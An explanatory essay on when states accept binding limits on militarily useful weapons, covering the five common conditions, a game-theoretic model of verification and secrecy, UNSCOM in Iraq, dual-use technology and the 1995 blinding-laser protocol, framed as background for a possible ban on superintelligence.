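# When states accept binding limits on militarily useful weapons, and whether they would accept a ban on superintelligence

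## What binding limits on weapons are and what is thought to make them possible

A binding limit on a weapon is a commitment, usually a treaty, by which states restrict how they develop, possess, deploy or use it. Such limits make up most of what diplomats call arms control. They are rare. As the think-tank analysts Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, states usually compete in military technology without agreeing to hold back. States also trust each other least during rivalries and wars, when limits would do the most good. Still, some limits have held for decades, and scholars have studied what the successful ones had in common. Their findings offer a way to judge a newer proposal, a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

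Most states have renounced poison gas under a 1993 treaty that forbids them to make, keep or use it. Yet *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than gas, kill more civilians and do more lasting damage to the land. States therefore do not give up weapons in proportion to the harm they do, and any explanation of binding limits has to account for this.

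Scharre and Lamberth agree that nuclear weapons are useful, but they doubt that gas is useless. Soldiers who expect gas have to fight in masks, which narrow their view, make breathing hard and spoil their aim, so an army can gain an advantage just by threatening to use it. Something other than uselessness must therefore explain why gas is absent from most battlefields.

### Kinds of limit, and what counts as success

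States can limit a weapon at any stage. They can try to stop the technology from spreading, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 does. They can forbid anyone to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon without restricting the technology behind it, as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines does. They can permit the weapon but cap the quantity, as the United States and Russia did for nuclear warheads and launchers in the New START treaty. Or they can regulate only what armies do in war, as the Hague conference of 1907 did when it prohibited the bombing of undefended cities.

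Most binding limits on weapons are bans, caps or rules of use. A ban allows none of the weapon, a cap limits its number or size, and a rule of use restricts how it may be used in war. A treaty can combine these. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons for most of its members, but it recognises five nuclear powers, whose only disarmament obligation is to negotiate towards it in good faith.

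The stage at which a limit applies may affect whether it lasts. Early treaties mostly restricted use, so militaries entered both world wars with gas, submarines or bombers that they had only promised not to use in certain ways. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that restraint would have been easier if militaries had not had these weapons, and for that reason they see the later treaties against production and stockpiling as an improvement. Their reasoning is speculative but sensible.

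Scharre and Lamberth count a limit on a weapon as successful only if it restrains how states develop, build, deploy or use the weapon. By this definition, success can be partial or temporary. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles counts as a success during the Cold War and a failure later. Unwritten restraint also counts, as when both superpowers held back from neutron bombs, nuclear weapons designed to kill mainly by radiation. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, uses a narrower test, under which a ban succeeds only if states both enact it and use the weapon less because of it.

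Verdicts on single cases deserve some suspicion, because they mean little without knowing which states actually gave something up. Scharre and Lamberth mark the 2008 ban on cluster munitions (bombs that scatter many small bomblets) as generally successful in their summary of historical attempts. But in their case study, they call it less successful than the landmine ban and name Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia among recent users of the weapon. They also quote Crootof's warning that it is hard to call a ban successful when most of the world ratifies it but the states that produce or use the weapon do not.

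### Five conditions

Scholars word their explanations differently, but five conditions keep turning up: low military value, a bright line, few possessors, verifiability and stigma.

Military value is how much a weapon helps a state win or deter wars, compared with the other means it has. It matters because states put their own security first. A weapon can work well and still be easy to give up if a substitute does most of the same job. States that renounced permanently blinding lasers in 1995, for instance, kept the right to use lasers that blind enemy troops for a moment. Crootof quotes M. W. Royse, who was already linking bans to military value in 1928 when he complained that the Hague delegates had spared high-explosive shells and torpedoes and condemned inefficient bullets and "perfectly useless" balloons.

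A bright line is a boundary so simple that all parties can tell without argument whether someone has crossed it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for bright lines. In the Second World War the main armies kept gas off the battlefield, largely by tacit agreement, and Schelling (1980) asks in *The Strategy of Conflict* whether they could have settled on any other rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Each of these rules makes some sense, and some might have been fairer to one side or the other. But enemies who can barely communicate have to guess which rule the other side has in mind, and one wrong guess may ruin the chance of any rule at all. A rule of "no gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and when that "some gas" leaves open. Schelling concludes that tacit limits need a difference in kind, because differences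 of degree give the parties no obvious place to stop.

His argument is strongest for wartime. Negotiators who have time and only one counterpart can agree on much more complicated rules, as they did in the Cold War treaties on missiles and warheads. Crootof gives reasons for clarity that also apply in peacetime: governments want to know what they are giving up before they ratify, they are less likely to spend research money on something plainly forbidden, and outsiders can spot and shame a violator.

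The number of possessors, meaning states that have the weapon or could soon build it, matters because a limit needs the consent of each one. Each additional possessor is another government that can refuse to sign, or sign and cheat, and cheating by one may give all the others a reason to rearm. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles needed the agreement of two governments, and it held while the Cold War lasted.

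Verification is any means by which a state learns whether others comply. Without it, a government cannot tell whether it is the only one holding back. States can sometimes verify compliance without inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no provision for verification, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because the signatories assumed they could watch each other's battleships under construction. In the 1970s the superpowers relied on their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which they called national technical means. Where a state can build a weapon in secret, verification may require inspections, but access that proves compliance can also expose secrets useful to an enemy.

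The last factor is stigma, a shared view that a weapon is illegitimate, so that having or using it damages a state politically. Stigma can decide whether states accept a limit when the weapon's military advantage is modest. How strongly a weapon is stigmatized does not closely match how much suffering it causes. Hindu law texts more than two thousand years old condemned poisoned arrows, and that long tradition probably helped bring about the modern ban on chemical weapons, though nobody has shown that death by poison is worse than death by shrapnel. A ban can also create stigma. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet in 2014 it pledged to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But public revulsion alone is not always enough. Decades of campaigning by scientists, churches and pacifists have not rid the world of nuclear weapons.

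### The three lists behind the conditions

The conditions summarize three lists. Watts (2015) examined weapons from poison and the crossbow to the atomic bomb in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* and identified six criteria: how effective the weapon is, how novel it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it disrupts the military or social order, and how notorious it is with the public. Crootof looked only at bans and found eight factors. Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists and grouped the factors into two dimensions, desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a limit depends on the weapon's military value relative to its perceived horribleness, a term they use broadly to cover cruelty, indiscriminate killing and threats to stability. Feasibility depends on clarity, the ability to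 comply, the ability to verify, and the number of states whose cooperation the limit requires. Arms control is most likely to succeed when both are high.

| Condition | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Effectiveness | Ineffective weapon; other means exist | Military value |
| Bright line | Not listed | Clear and narrow prohibition | Clarity |
| Few possessors | Not listed | Partly: which states commit, and how many | Number of states needed |
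| Verifiability | Not listed | Only as a benefit of clarity | Ability to verify |
| Stigma | Notoriety; untreatable wounds | Needless suffering; indiscriminate effects; public concern | Perceived horribleness |
| Outside the five | Novelty; deployment; disruptiveness | Prior regulation; state commitment in general | Ability to comply |

The first column has gaps because Watts asks which properties of a weapon make states accept or resist legal regulation, and a bright line or an inspection clause is part of the agreement, not the weapon. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) later merged Watts's list with her own into twelve factors, including whether anyone can identify violations.

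The five conditions do not include the ability to comply, but agreements have failed because states lacked it. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to obey in the First World War, but found that a surfaced submarine was very vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

The lists treat disruptive weapons differently. Watts takes disruptiveness as a strong sign that a limit will fail, because the powers threatened by a new weapon want to ban it, while everyone else wants to have it. The medieval Church banned the crossbow, which let a commoner kill a knight, but the ban had no effect on its spread. Scharre and Lamberth count disruption as a reason states seek limits, and cite the naval treaty of 1922, whose signatories feared a ruinous arms race. Both claims can be true, because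 a weapon that threatens one side's position gives the other side a motive to build it, while an arms race that threatens to bankrupt everyone gives them all a motive to stop.

Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on desirability, and they read Watts and Crootof as agreeing. That reading is roughly right but overstates their certainty. Watts writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important factor. Crootof declines to rank her factors, though she observes that most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, unmatched for their purpose. She names state commitment as the best indicator of success, which is true but not very informative, since commitment is close to what needs explaining.

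None of the three concludes that states only ever give up useless weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call that view "oversimplified", and gas is their main counterexample. Crootof agrees that chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations. Watts disagrees. He thinks they never offered enough advantage to count as effective, and that their chief use was to terrorise or to slow a prepared enemy. The disagreement is partly about what "effective" means, since a weapon that hampers the enemy has some value even if a state can do without it.

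The three lists are also not fully independent, because they draw on much the same cases. Their authors knew how each case had ended before they chose their factors. Watts concedes that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon itself. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a proposed limit than as a formula for predicting whether it will succeed. People do apply them to new proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that people proposing limits on military AI often look for specific capabilities where a limit is both mutually desirable and technically feasible, an approach it credits to Scharre and Lamberth.

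### Reciprocity and the force of law

An army at war may leave gas in storage, even though gas has military value, mostly because the enemy has it too. Reciprocity is restraint that lasts because each side expects the other to answer a violation in kind. A government that expects such an answer has to compare a war in which both sides use gas with a war in which neither does. A weapon that would be valuable if only one side used it may bring no advantage, or leave its user worse off, once the enemy replies.

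Before the 1925 protocol against gas warfare was ratified, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Restraint is weaker when the victims cannot retaliate. The Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad, for example, gassed his own people. The broadest evidence comes from the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. As Lamberth and Scharre report in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, he found that a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare.

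Scharre and Lamberth conclude that whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War and on bombing in the Second. But the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985 under which governments restrict exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons, has worked fairly well without legal force.

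Morrow's own results suggest that this is slightly overstated. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) finds that reciprocity is stronger when both warring parties have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratify are also more likely to comply, but ratification does not affect how other governments behave. His later book, which The New Rambler reviewed in *Gaming the Laws of War*, covers nine areas of conduct, such as the treatment of prisoners. It finds that joint ratification makes restraint more likely, but also makes tit-for-tat violations more likely once restraint fails. Treaties therefore seem to work by settling in advance what counts as a breach. Scharre and Lamberth grant that formal agreements help states coordinate in this way, so the two sides disagree less than their main claims suggest. However, Morrow's evidence concerns conduct in war and may not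 apply to promises about what a state builds in peacetime.

If military value alone determined whether states accept limits, limits would weaken steadily as weapons became more useful. The cases that test this are ordered roughly from low military value to high: blinding lasers, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, the warships and bombers of the years between the world wars, and nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons come last because militaries are still learning how useful they are. The ordering cannot be exact because military value changes with technology. For example, states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but much less willing once they had aeroplanes.

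## Why checking a deal can defeat it

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, around 2.2 per cent of world output. This spending buys bargaining power, among other things. A state with better weapons would do better in a war, so its rivals offer it better terms to avoid one. But both sides would be richer if they agreed on the same terms without buying the weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) therefore treats arming as a puzzle. War is puzzling for the same reason, but it is rare, unlike arming.

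The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret only partly explains why states fail to agree on arms limits. Unlike a government's resolve, which is hard to prove, weapons programmes are physical, so a state can prove it has none by letting the other side in to look. With enough access, the other side would catch any cheating at once, and neither would have to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse this access because it could expose military secrets, and they call the resulting dilemma the transparency–security trade-off.

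### A game between two states

Coe and Vaynman model this as a game between an arming state and a watching state. In each round, the two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence.

The watching state moves first. It can take a costly action, such as invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms, which ends the game. Otherwise it offers a division. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or refuses the offer. Refusal also means conflict. If it accepts, it decides in private whether to invest in a new weapon. If the investment fails, it has to invest again next round for another chance. Once an investment succeeds, everyone knows, and the watching state has to offer better terms from then on. The watching state may also detect an investment before it succeeds. It is more likely to do so if the arming state is open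 to monitoring, but openness may also leave the arming state worse off in a conflict.

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests. The watching state either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. In an online appendix to the article, Coe and Vaynman point out that the arming state stays closed because openness would weaken it in a fight, not to hide its investment, which both sides know about.

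In a deal, the arming state stops investing, and in exchange the watching state gives it better terms than it would otherwise get. If the watching state detects cheating, both go back to acting as they would without a deal.

Suppose there are no inspections, and the watching state relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

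where

- δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes next round's gains and losses count for less than this round's;
- λ is the probability that one round of investment produces the weapon;
- τ is the probability that the watching state detects an investment that has not succeeded yet;
- S is the surplus, meaning the value that the deal saves by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict;
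- k is the cost of one round of investment;
- W is the value of the arming state's position once it has the weapon, and V is the value of its position if the deal collapses.

The right side is what the arming state expects to gain by cheating for one round, and the left side is what it expects to lose. The surplus is the most the watching state can offer for compliance. The arming state loses this reward if its cheating is discovered, which happens if it finishes the weapon or if the watching state notices an unfinished attempt.

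Some numbers make this easier to follow. Let δ be 0.9, S be 1 and k be 0.05.

| Chance of success per round (λ) | Gain from arming (W−V) | Expected gain from cheating (right side) | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | None |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.31 | About 27% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.85 | About 93% |

The deal in the top row needs no monitoring, because the left side is 0.09 even when τ is zero. The payoffs are illustrative and do not come from solving the full game, in which S, W and V depend on one another.

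A more valuable weapon increases the gain from arming. This does not rule out a deal, but it raises the level of detection that the deal needs. Skill at building the weapon quickly has the same effect. A cap can therefore need less monitoring than a ban. Coe and Vaynman argue that if a state is good at making nuclear weapons, its rivals can watch it less closely under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a limit of zero, because a few secret warheads matter much more when the limit is zero. The kind of weapon also affects τ, since a cyber weapon would give spies far less to see than a battleship of similar importance.

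### What else inspectors learn

If spies and satellites are not good enough, the arming state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help the watching state in a war, such as where the air defences are, how low the ammunition stocks have fallen or which officers dislike the regime.

Coe and Vaynman therefore add a security requirement. Roughly, it compares the total value the two states have to share with what each could gain by breaking the deal. The watching state could attack or arm while the other side is open, and the arming state could throw out the inspectors and start investing. If these gains add up to more than the total, no division will keep both states in the deal.

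A deal with inspections therefore needs enough openness to deter the arming state from cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. It is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If each additional bit of access reveals a lot, no level does, and the two states go without a limit that would have benefited both.

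The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the treaty forbids. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow. Building the bomb is a smaller job, which a state could do on any of its many military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives. Inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would see much else. Secretive states also face a worse trade-off than open ones, because inspectors could learn more about them. As early as 1951, the CIA noted in a report that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but would also risk exposing more American secrets.

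### Iraq in the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered its nuclear programme. The United States had good reason not to rely on its own intelligence, which had missed how advanced Iraq's nuclear programme was before the war. Much of what Iraq continued to hide was discovered only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

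Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and the sites of his special security service. That service had the job of concealing the programmes, but it also protected Saddam while the United States was covertly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite recordings of meetings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

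Their worry was reasonable. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. American officials gave UNSCOM the intelligence about weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that intelligence gained through UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. A later Washington Post story, summarised in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera system without telling UNSCOM. A White House spokesman denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change.

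Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened, which is probably too strong. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that sanctions were unlikely to end if Iraq disclosed more and would stay in place if it kept denying, and that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their own officials. If so, Iraq could expect little reward for complying, and in the game no deal works without one. Both explanations can be true, but then secrecy alone does not explain why the deal failed.

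UNSCOM was meant to avoid the trade-off by acting as a third party that reported only on compliance. In 1999 a UN panel recommended that it use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, still see third parties as an option if both sides trust them to detect violations and keep secrets. Better satellites also help because they raise τ without requiring a state to admit inspectors, and they made the 1972 SALT I agreement possible. Governments can also decide that they need less secrecy, as Soviet leaders did before they accepted inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

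### How far military value still decides

Coe and Vaynman show (Corollary 2) that if inspectors could learn whether a state was arming, but nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if detection was imperfect. They reason that a state that catches cheating immediately is no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both sides have saved the cost of arming.

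This qualifies Scharre and Lamberth's view that military value is the most important influence on whether states want a limit. In the game, a state gives up a valuable weapon in return for better terms from the other side. A more valuable weapon requires better terms and closer monitoring, but the secrets exposed by the monitoring are what can make a deal impossible.

The corollary depends on some strong assumptions. The most important is that the watching state can find out about cheating and end the deal before the weapon is likely to be ready. Coe and Vaynman build this into the proof in their appendix by taking λ and k to be very small. Using the same illustrative values as before, with λ at 0.2, even perfect detection cannot save the deal once the gain from arming exceeds about 5.3. If the watching state could react sooner, so that λ fell to 0.1 and nothing else changed, a detection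 rate of about 49 per cent would save the deal even with a gain of 6. In the article, Coe and Vaynman write that a deal would survive even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. That seems to go further than their proof, which covers even a decisive weapon, but only one that would probably take many rounds to build.

Coe and Vaynman think their other assumptions matter less. They assume that inspections cost nothing, that the watching state never raises a false alarm, and that the states can divide the prize however they like. A modest rate of false alarms would not change the main results, but a high one would, because a state might comply and be punished anyway. The results are similar in an appendix version where both states can arm, but the savings from the deal have to outweigh both states' temptations to cheat. Neither version includes a third state that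 could build the weapon, so we can learn little from the game about limits that need many possessors to agree.

Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from Iraq, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. They calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, because the same rivalries also had other obstacles to a deal.

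### Telling military from civilian uses

Almost every technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so that label alone does not explain why states can limit some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) focus on two features. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version to military use. The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A treaty needs more monitoring when military and civilian uses look alike, and monitoring reveals more sensitive information when the technology is highly integrated.

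Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes to classify.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Fewest obstacles, as with long-range missiles since 1970 (2 episodes) | Spying or restricted inspections can work, as with warships (16 episodes) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspections are necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear material (6 episodes) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements, as with cyber weapons and drones (5 episodes) |

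Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so other states need inspectors inside. But those inspectors learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspections would let the Soviet Union steal civilian nuclear technology, but did not mention wider military secrets.

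The five episodes in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement reached in any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

The best evidence comes from anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s American officials were confident that they could tell an ordinary Soviet satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. By the late 1970s it was much harder to tell weapons from other spacecraft, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In a 1984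 report, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might disclose too much. Talks later in the 1980s failed as well. Bad relations between the superpowers do not fully explain these failures, since the early talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979.

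The evidence for the rest of the dead zone is weaker. An army that uses a technology for many purposes probably also values it highly, so integration and military value tend to go together. Some of these limits may have failed simply because states did not want them. Vaynman and Volpe claim that technology has its own effect on the outcome, not that it alone determines it.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors may be able to tell whether a system is military or civilian only by reading its code, and AI is likely to become part of so many weapons and products that access to the code could reveal far more than a treaty required. They call these obstacles insurmountable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports more hopeful views, including that inspectors could check AI chips and that designers could make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart.

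For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. Other states can observe the effects of an attack without inspecting the weapon, but only after the damage is done. Coe and Vaynman mention another possibility in a footnote. The great powers between the wars could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Inspectors would not have had to tell army lorries from commercial ones, but the economy would have had to do without lorries. A ban on building superintelligence for any purpose would work the same way. Inspectors would not have to separate military projects from civilian ones, but they would still have to tell superintelligence from legal AI, and states would have to give up the civilian benefits they expected from superintelligence.

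## Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states agreed to ban the use of lasers built to blind people permanently, which no army had yet used in battle. The ban is Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Protocol IV is the best-known modern example of a pre-emptive ban, meaning one agreed before the weapon is in general military service. People who want to ban newer weapons early often cite it as proof that this can work.

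### From science fiction to a treaty

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons to their targets, and a beam that enters the eye can destroy the retina. Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the talks that produced the 1980 convention, but other states rejected it. According to Watts, they disagreed about whether blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war forbid, and they feared that a ban would make them give up their other lasers too.

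Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland, at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Most governments knew little about the weapon and thought it belonged in science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991, the Red Cross brought experts together to study what lasers do to people. A strong enough beam can boil the water in eye tissue or set off a small explosion inside the eye. One researcher, blinded by accident in a laboratory, recalled a "distinct popping sound" and then streams of blood across his vision, and doctors could not repair the damage.

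The campaigners still had no battlefield victims of lasers to point to, so a 1994 Red Cross pamphlet compared the weapons with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Supporters of a ban also pointed out that no country blinded criminals as a punishment, though many still executed them.

Early in 1995, sellers advertised two laser weapons that could be used against people, which made it harder for ministries to treat the problem as distant. The United States had its own research programme and had strongly resisted any limit. Human Rights Watch and other groups lobbied against this position, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme shortly before the next round of talks. Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the department had prohibited lasers intended to blind. The Pentagon later said it did not want the treaty to cover accidental injuries from lasers designed for other purposes.

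The protocol entered into force in 1998, and states joined slowly. Watts counted 104 parties in 2015, nearly a third of which had joined more than five years after the protocol took effect. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, shows 111 as of March 2025. The United States, Russia and China are among them. Iran, North Korea and Syria have not joined even the parent convention.

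### What the protocol forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", or transferring them to anyone. The ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only purpose in combat or one of several. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. States may still develop, make and store these weapons.

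The protocol also defines permanent blindness as a loss of sight that is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. It equates serious disability with vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what most people can read from 200.

Many military lasers remain legal:

| Laser | Status under Protocol IV | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Forbidden | Meets the definition |
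| Dazzler | Allowed | Designed to blind only for a moment |
| Rangefinder or target designator | Allowed | Any blinding is a side effect |
| Laser aimed at cameras, sights or other optics | Allowed | Article 3 exempts it, even if it blinds someone |
| Laser designed to burn or kill people | Not covered | Blinding is not what it is for |

Armies must take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with their legal lasers, including training their troops. The exemption for optics is still large. A soldier looking through binoculars does not count as having unenhanced vision, and the lenses can concentrate the beam on the eye.

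The last row has attracted the most criticism. Crootof calls it "morally bizarre" to permit a laser that kills but not one that blinds. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* uses the same anomaly to question whether international law should ban particular technologies at all. The anomaly makes more sense as a bargain in which states were willing to give up one function they did not much need as long as they kept every other use of lasers.

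### Why the rule is about design

Negotiators could have set a technical limit, such as a maximum power, but eye damage also depends on wavelength, distance, length of exposure and any lenses in between. A limit low enough to protect eyes in all conditions would probably have outlawed useful rangefinders, as states had feared in the first negotiations.

A power threshold set in 1995 would also have caused problems later. The journalist Chapple reports in *Magic Bullet?* that some militaries have deployed laser weapons, which their makers promote as a defence against cheap attack drones. The US military had used lasers three times against drug cartel drones near the Texas border by August 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Is U.S. Using Lasers As Part Of Its Air Defense* (2026). A laser that can bring down a drone can presumably also blind a person. Under a strict power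 limit, governments would have had to choose between giving up these weapons, reopening the treaty and ignoring it. Under the actual rule, they can deploy them without an amendment because the weapons are designed to destroy drones.

An earlier pre-emptive ban set a threshold that did not last. In the 1860s arms makers developed bullets that exploded on impact. The first versions exploded only against a hard surface and were meant for ammunition wagons, but by 1867 they could also explode inside a human body. Russia offered to renounce them if others did the same. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, 19 states agreed not to use explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. Armies today routinely fire lighter explosive shells from automatic cannon and grenade launchers. The declaration's aim of sparing soldiers wounds worse than those needed to put them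 out of action has lasted.

The declaration's wording also did not cover bullets that expanded in the body without exploding. Britain began making one such bullet, the dum-dum, in the 1890s. The British government argued that the declaration did not apply, and it was right about the literal text, but it had more trouble answering the charge that it was ignoring the declaration's spirit. The Hague conference of 1899 prohibited expanding bullets as well, and by 1907 Britain had accepted the rule because using them was hurting its reputation.

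Another post on Just Security warns that bans on named technologies can become obsolete, and points to rapid progress in treating blindness. The protocol partly allows for this, because if doctors learned to reverse laser injuries, those injuries would no longer count as permanent blindness, and the ban would cover less without an amendment.

The main drawback of a rule about design is that outsiders find it hard to enforce. They can measure a laser's power if they obtain the laser, but its maker can always claim that a blinding weapon was designed to disable optical sights.

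### Accusations since 2016

Crootof wrote in 2015 that no party had violated the protocol and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Ukraine has since accused Russian-led forces in the Donbas of using them.

Three Ukrainian border guards suffered eye burns in 2016, and another was injured in March 2018 while watching enemy territory through an optical device. A Ukrainian official quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia reportedly tests prohibited blinding laser weaponry in Donbas* suspected that Russia was testing a new weapon, but the Ukrainians did not know what it was. Treatment restored the guards' eyesight by 80 to 100 per cent. The Kyiv Post also reported that another guard lost 80 per cent of the function of his right eye in October 2018, which the border service called the fifth such case.

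The guards' good recoveries do not clear the attackers, since a laser designed to blind is illegal even if it fails to do so. But nobody can show what a laser was designed for without identifying it, and the ban may not cover attacks on guards who were using optics. Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Russian-controlled militants reportedly use blinding laser weapons against Ukrainian border guards* names a Russian product sold as an "anti-sniper device" as the likely weapon, and argues that the exemption for optics has made the prohibition meaningless in the Donbas. That is too strong a judgment of the whole protocol, but a violator could use the exemption to defend itself.

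Ukrainian diplomats responded by invoking Article 1 of the protocol. Ukrinform's *OSCE mission says surveillance cams in Zolote get laser-blinded* mentioned that earlier protest when reporting that lasers had hit cameras belonging to the international mission monitoring the ceasefire. The protocol was little help to Ukraine with the cameras because it protects only eyes.

More recent accusations come from confrontations outside war. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). In November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at British pilots tracking it, which the Royal Navy (2025) called reckless. The British defence minister, John Healey, said that "military options" were ready if the ship became a threat,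 according to Reuters' *UK Says ‘Military Options Ready’ as Russian ship Uses Lasers* (2025). The War Zone's *Russian spy ship targets Royal Air Force jets with laser* notes that the type of laser was unclear, and that some lasers only obscure vision temporarily while others do permanent damage.

None of these incidents is a proven violation. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that the ban had worked "remarkably well" so far. That still seems roughly right, since even the worst accusations involve a handful of injuries rather than the routine blinding of enemy soldiers.

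### Why states could give them up

Blinding lasers score well on nearly all of the five conditions. They added little to what armies already had. A laser beam is not deflected by wind or gravity, but Watts points out that it can hit only what is in its line of sight, and soldiers could already reach those targets with other weapons. Dazzlers, which American forces used in Iraq, can often do the same job as blinding lasers. Blinding lasers still had some military value, because some studies expected them to have a devastating effect on enemy morale.

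The ban is also clear on paper, and Scharre and Lamberth cite it alongside "no gas" as an example of a simple rule. The exemption for optics makes it less clear in practice.

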